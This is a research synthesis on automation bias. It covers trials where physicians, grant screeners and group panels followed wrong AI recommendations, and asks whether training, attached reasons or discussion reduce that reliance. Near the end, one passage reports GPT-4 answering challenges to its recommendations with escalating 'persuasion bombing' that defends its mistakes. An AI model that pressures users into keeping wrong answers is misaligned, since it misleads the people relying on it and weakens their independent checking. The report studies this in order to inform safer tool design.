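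Three physicians marked the answers. They didn't know who had written each answer or which group the writer was in, according to the trial's protocol, also called *Trust or Verify?* (2025). A marker who kept seeing the same odd diagnosis might have guessed that it came from a planted error, but the fixed marking scheme left little room to favour either group.

| Average per case | Correct advice throughout | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
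|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from the researchers' statistical analysis, so they don't match a simple subtraction of the two scores.

The 14-point loss probably understates the harm of reading a wrong recommendation, because it is an average over six cases and only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three, physicians lost about 28 points in each case with an error. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, those who consulted it lost about 40 points in the cases with errors. Both estimates are rough, since catching one error might have made a physician warier of the next recommendation.

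Scores varied much more in the group that received wrong advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7 in the other group), which suggests that the errors badly misled some physicians and barely affected others.

### What an untrained group would add

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the effect of wrong advice. To find out whether training reduced it, the researchers would have needed physicians who had not taken the course, half of them with correct advice and half with errors. The benefit of the course would then be:

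benefit of training = points lost to wrong advice without training − points lost to wrong advice with training

The trial measured only how much trained physicians lost to AI errors, which was 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented 11 points of loss. If they would also have lost 14, the course did not protect physicians from errors. The course could even have increased the loss, say from 8 points, by making physicians confident that they would notice a mistake and so less inclined to look for one.

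A trial with all four groups would have to be fairly large because it compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. If scores varied as much as they did in Qazi's trial, adding two untrained groups of 22 would reliably detect only a benefit of about 12 points or more. Detecting a 7-point benefit would take roughly 240 physicians instead of 88.

The researchers would also have to choose at random who took the course first. Physicians who volunteer for 20 hours of teaching about AI may like AI more than their colleagues do, so comparing them with people who never signed up would mix the effect of the course with the effect of their enthusiasm. A funder could avoid this and still train everyone by testing a random half of its assessors before the course and the other half after it.

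### Would a wrong colleague have done as much harm?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu made a different objection, arguing that any wrong information lowers diagnostic scores, whatever its source. A misleading textbook or a mistaken colleague might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. If so, the trial measured how people respond to bad advice in general, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

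The trial can't rule this out, because nobody received the same errors from a human source. The researchers could find out by adding a group that saw identical wrong recommendations attributed to a senior physician. If the errors lowered scores more when attributed to ChatGPT than to the physician, the difference would be automation bias. If scores fell equally, Zwaan and colleagues would be right.

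In Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist made no significant difference to accuracy, which favours Zwaan and colleagues' interpretation. But that advice was a short note on an image, and ChatGPT's long, fluent recommendations might seem either more or less authoritative.

The objection matters little to a funder deciding whether to show assessors an AI review, because the review will contain some errors and assessors will accept some of them, whatever the cause. It matters more to someone designing a training course. If people follow plausible advice from any source, a lecture on how language models work may miss the cause of the problem, and practice in checking a second opinion against the file might do more good.

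### The tool's gain and the course's gain

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier companion trial by the same group, tested the benefits of AI access. It began with 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan, and 58 finished. After the physicians were trained, the researchers randomly assigned them to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4o. The trial used the same type of marking scheme as the later one.

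Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% per case and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case, so the tool made physicians more accurate but not faster. This matters to funders that hope AI will shorten assessment, although the 75-minute limit may have led both groups to fill the time available.

The 27.5-point gain is the effect of the tool among people trained to use it, and the effect of the training itself is unknown. The trial's advance registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required every participant to complete at least ten hours of training, and LUMS, the university in Lahore that led the research, says they all completed 20. LUMS also says the study suggests that access to AI tools is not enough and that training in evaluating their output is essential. That may be true, but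 the trial gave no one access without training, so it offers no evidence either way.

The Pakistani trial had no untrained group, and Goh and colleagues' American trial can't reliably substitute for one. GPT-4 raised the median score by only two points in the American trial, while Pakistani physicians who had taken a course gained far more from GPT-4o. The course may not explain the difference, because the Americans already scored 74% without GPT-4, against 42.6% for the Pakistani physicians without GPT-4o, and so had much less to gain. The two trials also used different models, and the chatbot may help more where specialists and good reference sources are scarce.

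Even with training, physicians didn't take full advantage of the AI. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must have rejected, overlooked or never asked for some good advice. But they were sometimes right to hold back. According to LUMS, physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which lead researcher Ihsan Ayyub Qazi said involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed.

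Trained physicians in the companion trial scored 42.6% without AI, which gives a rough idea of how physicians in the planted-error trial would have done without it. If the physicians who received errors scored 84.9%, like the other group, on the three cases without errors, they must have scored about 62% on the three cases with errors to average 73.3% overall. That is well above 42.6%, so wrong advice may have left them no worse off than no advice, perhaps because a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis could still list some correct findings and sensible tests.

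This comparison depends on the cases being about equally difficult, and they may not have been. Physicians with unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% in the planted-error trial and 71.4% in the other, so the planted-error trial may have had easier cases, stronger physicians or better recommendations. Adding that 13.5-point difference to the 42.6% gives an unaided score of about 56%, and these numbers are too rough to distinguish that from 62%. Still, a good part of the 14 points may come from physicians missing the help that correct advice would have given them, rather than from the errors leading them away from diagnoses they would have got right on their own.

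### What short lessons change

Few funders could ask panel members to give up 20 hours. A lecture or a page of guidance is more realistic, and researchers have tested both.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 second-year medical students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through diagnoses in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence. The lecture was part of the exercise, so, as in Qazi's trial, it is hard to say how the students would have done without it. They had not yet begun their clinical placements, and a student who has been told that chatbots make mistakes still needs medical knowledge to recognise a particular wrong diagnosis.

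In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had high-school students solve maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly, while the rest received no training. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but it led students to ignore correct recommendations more often.

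When an AI tool is usually right, general suspicion of AI leads assessors to reject a lot of correct output. Kim and colleagues found that about 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of published papers were correct. If a lesson made a referee 20 percentage points less likely to accept each such criticism, right or wrong, she would accept about 3 fewer wrong criticisms and 17 fewer right ones out of every 100.

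Other lessons seem to have worked better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. This is consistent with Puppart and Aru, since a student can get better at managing a chatbot conversation and still believe a wrong answer.

A course can also raise people's AI literacy scores without improving the skills that matter most to an assessor. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models by playing the part of one. They scored 55.22 in total on a ten-part AI literacy scale, compared with 51.44 for a control group. About two-thirds of the difference came from the parts on understanding data, programming AI and understanding AI concepts. On the two parts about recognising AI persuasion and its influence, the trained group scored only 0.11 and 0.13 points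 higher, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

These questionnaire answers don't show how often anyone followed wrong advice, but they illustrate why a quiz at the end of a course is a poor test of whether the course stops panel members from accepting wrong AI output. A panel member could correctly explain that a language model predicts the next word and then copy its false statement about the sample size into her report.

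### Meeting the failures in practice

Assessors might learn more from catching a tool's mistakes than from hearing that it makes them. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this idea with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants experienced the aid giving wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that it could.

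The researchers then recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked at. Practice with failures made participants less complacent. They checked more of the information than those who had only heard about failures, but still didn't check all of it. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

The experiment had only 24 participants, too few to establish how much practice helps. Its setting also differs from a panel's, because a simulated plant has instruments that settle whether the aid is right. Its way of measuring reliance would suit panels well, though, because a funder's software can record whether an assessor opened the budget before accepting the AI's statement that the budget was sound.

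*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests similar practice for clinicians, using simulations where some of the AI's recommendations are deliberately wrong. It also suggests that they assess the patient before looking at the AI's output, and pause when that output conflicts with what they see at the bedside. The review didn't test these proposals.

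For a funding panel, the exercise could use ten old proposals, each with an AI summary and review. In three of them, the organisers would plant the sort of mistake that language models make, such as turning "8 of 11 patients" into "most patients", inventing a missing ethics statement or overlooking a budget that exceeds the cap. The assessor would write her report and then see which mistakes had got into it. Unlike a slide that says "AI summaries may contain errors", this would teach her what to look for and how thoroughly she checks when she is busy.

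The seven sound reviews matter as much as the three flawed ones because the exercise should also show whether an assessor rejects good advice. The feedback should tell her which correct criticisms she dismissed. People who have just taken a course are probably more alert than usual, so the organisers should repeat the test a few months later with different mistakes.

Even a good exercise might protect assessors only from the mistakes they practised on. An assessor who has learned to check sample sizes may still not notice that a summary attributes a collaborator's results to the applicant. The funder would also have to rewrite the exercise when it changed its AI model, because a new model may make different mistakes.

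Training may also work better alongside changes to how the software presents its advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the group that ran the two Pakistani trials, tested one such change with 72 physicians who, as before, had all had AI training.

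## Do reasons attached to an AI recommendation help assessors catch its errors?

In most experiments, attaching reasons to an AI recommendation makes people more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers had hoped that reasons would help people catch errors, because a written argument gives the reader something to check. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an early study, from the University of Washington and Microsoft in 2021, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, correct or not. In a later experiment, the one that most resembles a funding panel, reasons written by a language model had much the same effect.

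### Forty-eight proposals at MIT Solve

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which receives thousands of applications a year. Its staff reject about half of them before outside judges see any, and the experiment concerned this first cut. The researchers took a random 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Between April and June 2024, 228 people made 3,002 decisions to pass or fail them, using MIT Solve's five criteria:

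1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Is there at least a prototype?
3. Does the proposal address the challenge question?
4. Does it depend on technology?
5. Is it good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time?

A proposal has to pass all five criteria. MIT Solve's regular screeners told the researchers that they consider criteria 2, 3 and 4 objective, because the answers are matters of fact, and criteria 1 and 5 subjective, because the answers depend on opinion or gut instinct.

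The researchers had GPT-4 judge each proposal on each criterion, using decisions from the previous year as examples. For every criterion, it wrote about 200 words of reasons and estimated the probability that the proposal would pass. Any probability below 75% counted as a fail, so the AI recommended passing only 20 of the 48 proposals. The researchers chose this threshold because MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of its applications, but they call the figure somewhat arbitrary. A lower threshold would have produced fewer rejections for screeners to follow.

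Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order. The conditions were no recommendation, the AI's pass or fail verdict on each criterion, and the same verdicts with reasons. Screeners had two and a half minutes per proposal. Everyone had the full application and could open an AI-written summary, so even screeners without recommendations could get some help from AI.

Screeners who saw no AI recommendations passed 68% of proposals. Those who saw recommendations without reasons passed 62%, and those who saw recommendations with reasons passed 57%. The table shows how often screeners agreed with the AI, broken down by what it recommended.

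| The AI's recommendation | Screeners who didn't see it | Screeners who saw it without reasons | Screeners who saw it with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

Reasons made a significant difference only in the bottom row, where they raised agreement with the AI by almost 12 percentage points. The AI's verdicts in that row were also the least related to screeners' own judgments. Screeners who didn't see the recommendations passed 76.3% of the proposals that the AI rejected on subjective grounds and 78.0% of those it approved. More than half of the screeners who could read the AI's reasons rejected the proposals it had rejected on subjective grounds.

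This is probably because subjective reasons are hard to check. A screener who reads that a proposal has no prototype can look for one, but if she reads that it isn't worth an outside reviewer's time, she has no fact to look up. With two and a half minutes to decide, a coherent argument may be the best basis she has for her decision.

These figures don't show that the screeners were wrong to follow the AI. Interviews suggested that people often give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear reason to reject it, and a programme that can advance only half its applications can't do that for many of them.

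### Experts and mouse clicks

The reasons influenced experts and non-experts about equally. The main exception was that when the AI recommended passing a proposal and gave reasons, the increase in passes came mostly from non-experts.

The paper counts anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert, a group of 20 staff and 52 outside reviewers and other affiliates. The 156 "community screeners" were all students or recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates who took part for course credit. An MIT Solve employee may know the five criteria well but know little about health care in poor countries, so the comparison tests experience of the competition much more than subject expertise. Still, panel members also have experience of a funder's criteria, and here that experience offered little protection against persuasive reasons.

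The researchers also counted how often screeners other than the MIT Solve staff clicked on the page, as a rough measure of how closely they engaged with a proposal. When the AI rejected a proposal on objective criteria and gave its reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. When it rejected a proposal on subjective criteria without giving reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to agree with it.

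Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners who disagreed with a factual reason looked for evidence to justify passing the proposal. They also suggest that screeners who saw an unexplained subjective rejection had to work out for themselves what was wrong, while those who saw reasons already had an answer and didn't need to look. This is plausible, but clicks are weak evidence for it. The study didn't assign screeners to click more, so those who already doubted the AI may have clicked to confirm their doubts. A click also doesn't show that the screener read what it opened.

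### Did the reasons improve the decisions?

The researchers have reported the experiment in at least three versions, and the headline changes from one to the next. All cover the same 228 people and 48 proposals, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. This probably means 19 percentage points, because in the 2024 version agreement rose from 54% without recommendations to 73% with unexplained ones and 75% with explained ones. A 19% increase on 54% would reach only 64%. The 2025 version also reports that screeners agreed more when the reasons were more persuasive and when they were consistent across the five criteria.

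In a supplementary analysis in the 2024 version, which used external judges' ratings of quality, screeners who saw bare recommendations chose better proposals than those who saw no recommendations or saw recommendations with reasons. According to the 2025 abstract, both kinds of AI help worked better than unaided screening, and reasons brought no further improvement. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that in the 2026 version, bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not. The versions disagree about whether explained recommendations are better than no AI, but none finds that they are better than bare ones.

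The 2026 version also reports that reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that should have gone through. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the consultancy Okoone, these were proposals that four human experts would have advanced. The post adds that reasons also reduced the number of weak proposals that screeners let through.

A shift like this can leave overall accuracy unchanged. If the reasons lead screeners to reject ten more proposals out of every hundred, five weak and five strong, the screeners correct five mistakes and make five new ones. But outside judges still review a weak proposal that gets through, while a strong one that the screeners reject gets no further review. The 2025 abstract also reports "concerning evidence" that the extra rejections may fall on unconventional proposals with high potential, which are probably the ones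 a funder would most regret losing.

If the four experts tend to undervalue odd ideas, the experiment would underestimate how many good ones the screeners rejected. Wright also describes the 228 evaluators as experienced, but two-thirds were students or recent graduates.

### The tool MIT Solve put to work

MIT Solve later developed a screening tool with the same universities and used it on its annual competitions. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* explains that the tool gives each application a probability of passing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide only the uncertain cases, which are marked "To Review", and the tool decides the rest alone, as CRANE's did.

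MIT Solve says it was extremely careful about outright fails, and the results fit that. Staff rejected between 59% and 73% of the "To Review" applications, depending on the competition, and only 3% of that group became semi-finalists. MIT Solve also audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed, and people agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people would have rejected. In the other two, it had rejected an application that people had passed. On a second look, the reviewers decided that one of those rejections was correct and the other was a mistake, though they didn't expect the mistakenly rejected application to have reached the semi-finals.

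The tool's reasons were less reliable than its verdicts. When the tool and people both rejected an application, people thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong 53% of the time. The most common mistakes were about how well the idea fitted the challenge and how it used technology, both of which the screeners in the experiment had classed as objective questions. Reviewers judged 63% of the longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but MIT Solve says it isn't yet ready to send them.

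A mistake in the tool's reasons doesn't show that its verdict is wrong, since half of the rejections that people endorsed came with a bad reason. An assessor who agrees with the verdict still shouldn't copy the reasons into feedback, because the applicant might be told that she failed for something she didn't do.

MIT Solve evaluated its own tool, and it doesn't say whether the auditors knew the tool's verdicts before forming their own. If they did, the result of 70 out of 80 probably makes the tool look better than it is.

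### Why wrong verdicts come with good reasons

In the MIT Solve experiment, GPT-4 first wrote out step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation, then a probability. The reasoning could influence the probability because it came earlier in the same text. But like any narrative explanation, it need not show how the model decided, and Lane and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different evaluations. GPT-4 might emphasize a proposal's weaknesses in one run and fail it, then emphasize its strengths in another and pass it, with a fluent explanation each time.

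Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how an AI's reasoning affects the people who read it. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 written cases each and asked them to choose the right drug from five. The students spread 100 percentage points across the five options to show how likely they thought each was to be right, then did so again after seeing GPT-4o's recommendation, with or without its reasoning. The AI was right 73.4% of the time, and the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions on their own.

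When the AI was right, adding its reasoning raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, the reasoning lowered their accuracy by 4.9 points and made them more certain of their answers. With reasons attached, students moved their points as if they believed the AI was 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Both figures are too high, though the gap between them suggests that students could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

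The researchers explain this with a "persuasiveness weight", which a reader applies to the evidence for the AI's answer:

persuasiveness weight = exp(λ × q)

Here q is the quality of the explanation and λ is how much that quality sways the reader. If λ is zero, the weight is 1 and quality makes no difference. If λ is positive, a better argument moves the reader further towards the AI's answer. Khanna and colleagues assume that the AI argues no better when it is right, because it writes from the information in front of it, without access to the true answer. Under that assumption, a better argument is no reason to trust the answer more. Human explanations can be more revealing, and they cite work showing that people who are unsure tend to hesitate and hedge, which gives listeners a clue.

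A reviewer's sums might go as follows. She thinks a proposal has a 60% chance of deserving money, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A tool that is right 73% of the time, for good and bad proposals alike, says "do not fund". This verdict is 2.7 times as likely for a bad proposal as for a good one (73 ÷ 27), so her odds should fall to about 0.56 to 1, or 36%. If a fluent paragraph makes her treat the tool as 88% accurate, she divides by 7.3 instead and ends at 17%. (This leaves aside the problem that she and the tool are judging the same text, which should make her move less in both cases.)

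The fluent paragraph gave her no grounds for going from 36% to 17%, but a fact she has checked might. If the tool flags that the budget exceeds the cap and she confirms this in the budget, she has learnt something about the proposal that is true regardless of who pointed it out.

Khanna and colleagues found that an AI's reasoning misled students more when the AI also showed its uncertainty. Some students saw a single answer, and others saw the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, its reasoning lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in the version with probabilities, compared with 3.1 points in the single-answer version. The researchers think the probabilities left students unsure and the reasoning then persuaded them.

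### Are reasons worth having on average?

Explanations helped the medical students on balance, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. The net effect is:

net effect = (share of cases where the AI is right × gain) − (share where it is wrong × loss)

With the figures above, the net gain from giving reasons is 0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points. If the gain when the AI is right and the loss when it is wrong were the same for other tools, reasons would help on balance whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time.

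That threshold assumes that both kinds of change matter equally. If losing a right answer mattered three times as much as gaining one, the AI would have to be right 70% of the time to justify giving reasons. A funder that cares most about not rejecting good proposals might weigh them that way. It would also have to know how often its tool is right, and Thelwall and colleagues' results on grant scoring aren't encouraging. A funder can't work out its exact threshold from the medical students' figures, but the figures show why a tool accurate enough to justify reasons in one setting may not be in another.

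Khanna and colleagues also estimate that explanations would be worth $1.82 billion a year across health care if everyone received them. In their introduction, they base this on 500 million diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error. Multiplying those figures by 3.3 points gives about $182 billion, a hundred times as much. Either the calculation has another step or it contains a mistake, so it would be unwise to quote the dollar figures.

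### Other people, other tasks

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used an easier task and stronger persuasion. Working from a table of facts, 320 online participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

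None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy compared with seeing the prediction alone, but they made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy can stay the same if the extra right and wrong answers roughly cancel out. Participants learnt after each answer whether it was correct, so they had a better chance than most assessors to notice that a good argument doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

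The explanations in this experiment added little, because everything they discussed was already in the table. Much AI-written reasoning about a grant proposal also discusses only what is already in the proposal. But a proposal is forty pages long, so a paragraph that directs the assessor to the right page could save her time even if its conclusion is wrong.

Doctors seem to cope better with AI explanations than lay people do. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which members of the public and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only an AI's diagnosis, some also saw a language model's explanation, and some saw pictures of similar conditions. Wrong AI diagnoses lowered the public's accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with one.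 Explanations also often made lay people more confident in wrong answers, even when the explanations were deliberately poor.

The physicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation contradicted their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% when the AI explained its diagnosis and by 25.8% when it gave the diagnosis alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But explanations brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy, so they had a better idea of when they might be wrong. This may be very useful to a panel, because a member who knows she is unsure can say so in the meeting.

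This seems to conflict with the MIT Solve experiment, where experts were swayed about as much as students, but both results may be right. A physician can check "irregular border" against the photograph, while a screener can check "not good enough for a reviewer's time" only against her own opinion. The MIT Solve experts were also experts in the competition rather than in medicine.

Khanna and colleagues' results look even less reassuring for experts. The most competent students who were also suitably unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. Weak students who were overconfident gained 9.9 and lost about 2.5. Part of this is arithmetic, because only students who would otherwise have chosen the right drug can lose a right answer when the AI is wrong. The researchers also measured competence with a ten-question test,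 so chance will have put some students in the wrong group. The result still gives funders reason to doubt that their most careful reviewers will benefit most from the AI's reasons.

### When reasons do help

The strongest argument for giving reasons is that an assessor can't question a verdict if she doesn't know what it is based on. Suppose an AI marks a proposal down because "the team has not worked together before", and the assessor knows that the team has published six papers together. If the AI had given only a score of 4, she would not have seen the mistake. Khanna and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act similarly calls for high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output.

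The reasons attached to an AI recommendation can alert an assessor to a problem, such as a tool that penalises applicants for their English. But a good reason doesn't rule that problem out, because the tool may have penalised the English anyway and given a plausible reason about the methods.

Reasons also help more when checking them takes little effort compared with the consequences of being wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people accept wrong AI answers less often when engaging with an explanation takes less effort or brings more benefit. "The sample is too small" is slow to check if the assessor has to search the proposal for the sample size. She can check "The sample is 11 patients (page 14), and the team needs 70% of them to stay" in a minute. "The idea lacks novelty"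 could take her an afternoon in the library, even with a page number.

Leaving out the verdict is one way to make AI explanations less persuasive. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes explanations that tell readers which features of a text to look for but not what to conclude from them. For a proposal, the prompts might be "Look for how many patients took part in the pilot" and "Look for whether the budget table matches the staffing plan". The assessor then has to reach her own verdict, though the model can still mislead her by omitting something, as a summary can.

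A tool could also give reasons both for accepting a proposal and for rejecting it. According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers propose testing this. An assessor would then see that the tool can write a fluent case for either decision, which might teach her more than a warning label. The risk is that she follows whichever argument agrees with her first impression.

Khanna and colleagues prefer to show explanations only some of the time. From the students' data, they calculated that giving everyone explanations would achieve 52% of the benefit of a perfect policy, showing them only when the AI is unusually confident would achieve 70%, and showing them only to less competent users would achieve 75%. Nobody has tried these policies on real users. A policy based on the AI's confidence works only if the AI is right more often when it is confident, which a funder would have to test. Giving explanations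 only to the weaker members of a panel would also mean telling them why.

Readers don't always want reasons. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes research by Alex Chan on why people turn away from explanations that are available to them. If a funder puts the reasons behind a button, few assessors may press it. That might do no harm if the reasons mostly serve to persuade, but assessors would miss any that point to a real mistake.

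An assessor who doubts a recommendation might instead ask the chatbot to justify it. MIT Sloan reports a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG, who used GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they challenged its answers, it often responded with more persuasion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". A reviewer who asks "are you sure the sample is too small?" may therefore get a longer and more convincing defence of the same mistake, when they could check the sample size in the proposal.

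## Does deciding as a panel correct one member's reliance on AI?

Deciding together doesn't reliably correct reliance on AI. In one experiment, pairs made about as many errors with an automated aid as people working alone. In another, groups followed wrong AI predictions more often than individuals did. Neither experiment used expert assessors.

People could reasonably have expected a better result, because panel members can correct one another. Suppose one member has read only the AI summary of the blood-pressure app proposal and believes that the pilot study went well. A colleague who has read the whole proposal can tell her that the pilot had 11 patients, but only if he noticed the number and mentions it. If they have all read only the summary, discussion won't reveal the omission, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

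### Three opinions or one

A small calculation shows how much a panel can lose in this way. Suppose three assessors answer a question with a definite answer, such as whether a budget exceeds the cap, and the majority decides. Each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

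If all three instead follow an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time. The table includes an intermediate case where each member follows the AI on a random half of the questions and judges the rest alone.

| How members decide | Each member is wrong | The majority is wrong | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 10.4% | 1.5% |
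| Following the AI half the time | 20% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Always following the AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The majority's error rate nearly doubles, and unanimity becomes much weaker evidence that the verdict is right. Each member's accuracy stays the same, so a funder that checked its assessors one at a time would miss the problem.

If the AI were wrong less than 10.4% of the time, a panel that always copied it would do better than three independent members, although the members would then add nothing. Human errors are also never fully independent, because reviewers from one field share blind spots, so 10.4% underestimates a real panel's error rate.

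### Two people watching the same aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeated the flight simulator experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, and published the results in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

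The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the wrong directives, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number. Telling participants that they must check every directive didn't help significantly, and neither did showing the word "verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

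One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors at spotting flashes on a screen as people working alone. A panel member who knows that two colleagues have the same proposal may likewise read it less carefully. But Skitka didn't measure effort in the pairs, and the arithmetic may have distracted the second student.

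The experiment also provides little evidence about discussion, because each event lasted ten seconds and the students had hardly any time to talk. A panel might discuss a proposal for ten minutes.

### Groups that had to agree

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age and previous offences, and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used. COMPAS was right in only 57% of these cases. Ninety-three participants worked alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

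| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct predictions overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. Groups agreed with the AI more often, by 13 percentage points when it was right and 15 when it was wrong, so they followed it more without getting better at judging when to follow it. The AI was right only slightly more than half the time, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same shifts would have improved accuracy by about 10 points.

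Majority voting alone wouldn't explain the increase in agreement with wrong predictions. If three people each had a 53% chance of agreeing with a wrong prediction, the majority would do so about 55% of the time, not 68%. The chat logs suggest that the increase also came from some groups using the AI to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Others opened the discussion by saying they agreed with the AI, which gave the group a starting point before anyone had discussed the defendant.

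When a panel is evenly split over two proposals, even a weak AI score may be a better tiebreaker than a coin toss. But two members may disagree because one of them has noticed something the other missed, and if they turn to the AI before discussing why they disagree, the panel may never find out what it was.

Discussion did seem to narrow a racial gap in accuracy. People working alone were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while for groups the gap was under 2 points. Groups that correctly overruled the AI were also more confident in their decision than individuals who did so. Groups whose members had judged earlier cases differently relied on the AI less than more uniform groups, but they were no more accurate.

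This experiment is only a rough guide to funding panels. The participants were lay people who met in an anonymous chatroom and had no professional reputation at stake. Chiang and colleagues showed them the AI's prediction from the start, so the 68% includes cases where a group would have made the same mistake without it. No groups worked without AI, and 22 of the 93 individuals worked alone only because no group had formed for them.

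### An AI that argues against the AI

Some groups ask a member to act as devil's advocate and argue against the prevailing view. According to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), this encourages discussion, but the objections can seem inauthentic and the person who makes them may become less accepted in the group. A chatbot could raise the objections without putting a member's acceptance at risk.

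Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a chatbot as devil's advocate with 350 online participants in 120 groups. Each person first predicted alone whether a defendant would reoffend. The group then saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case and decided by majority. In some groups, the chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either asked a few questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

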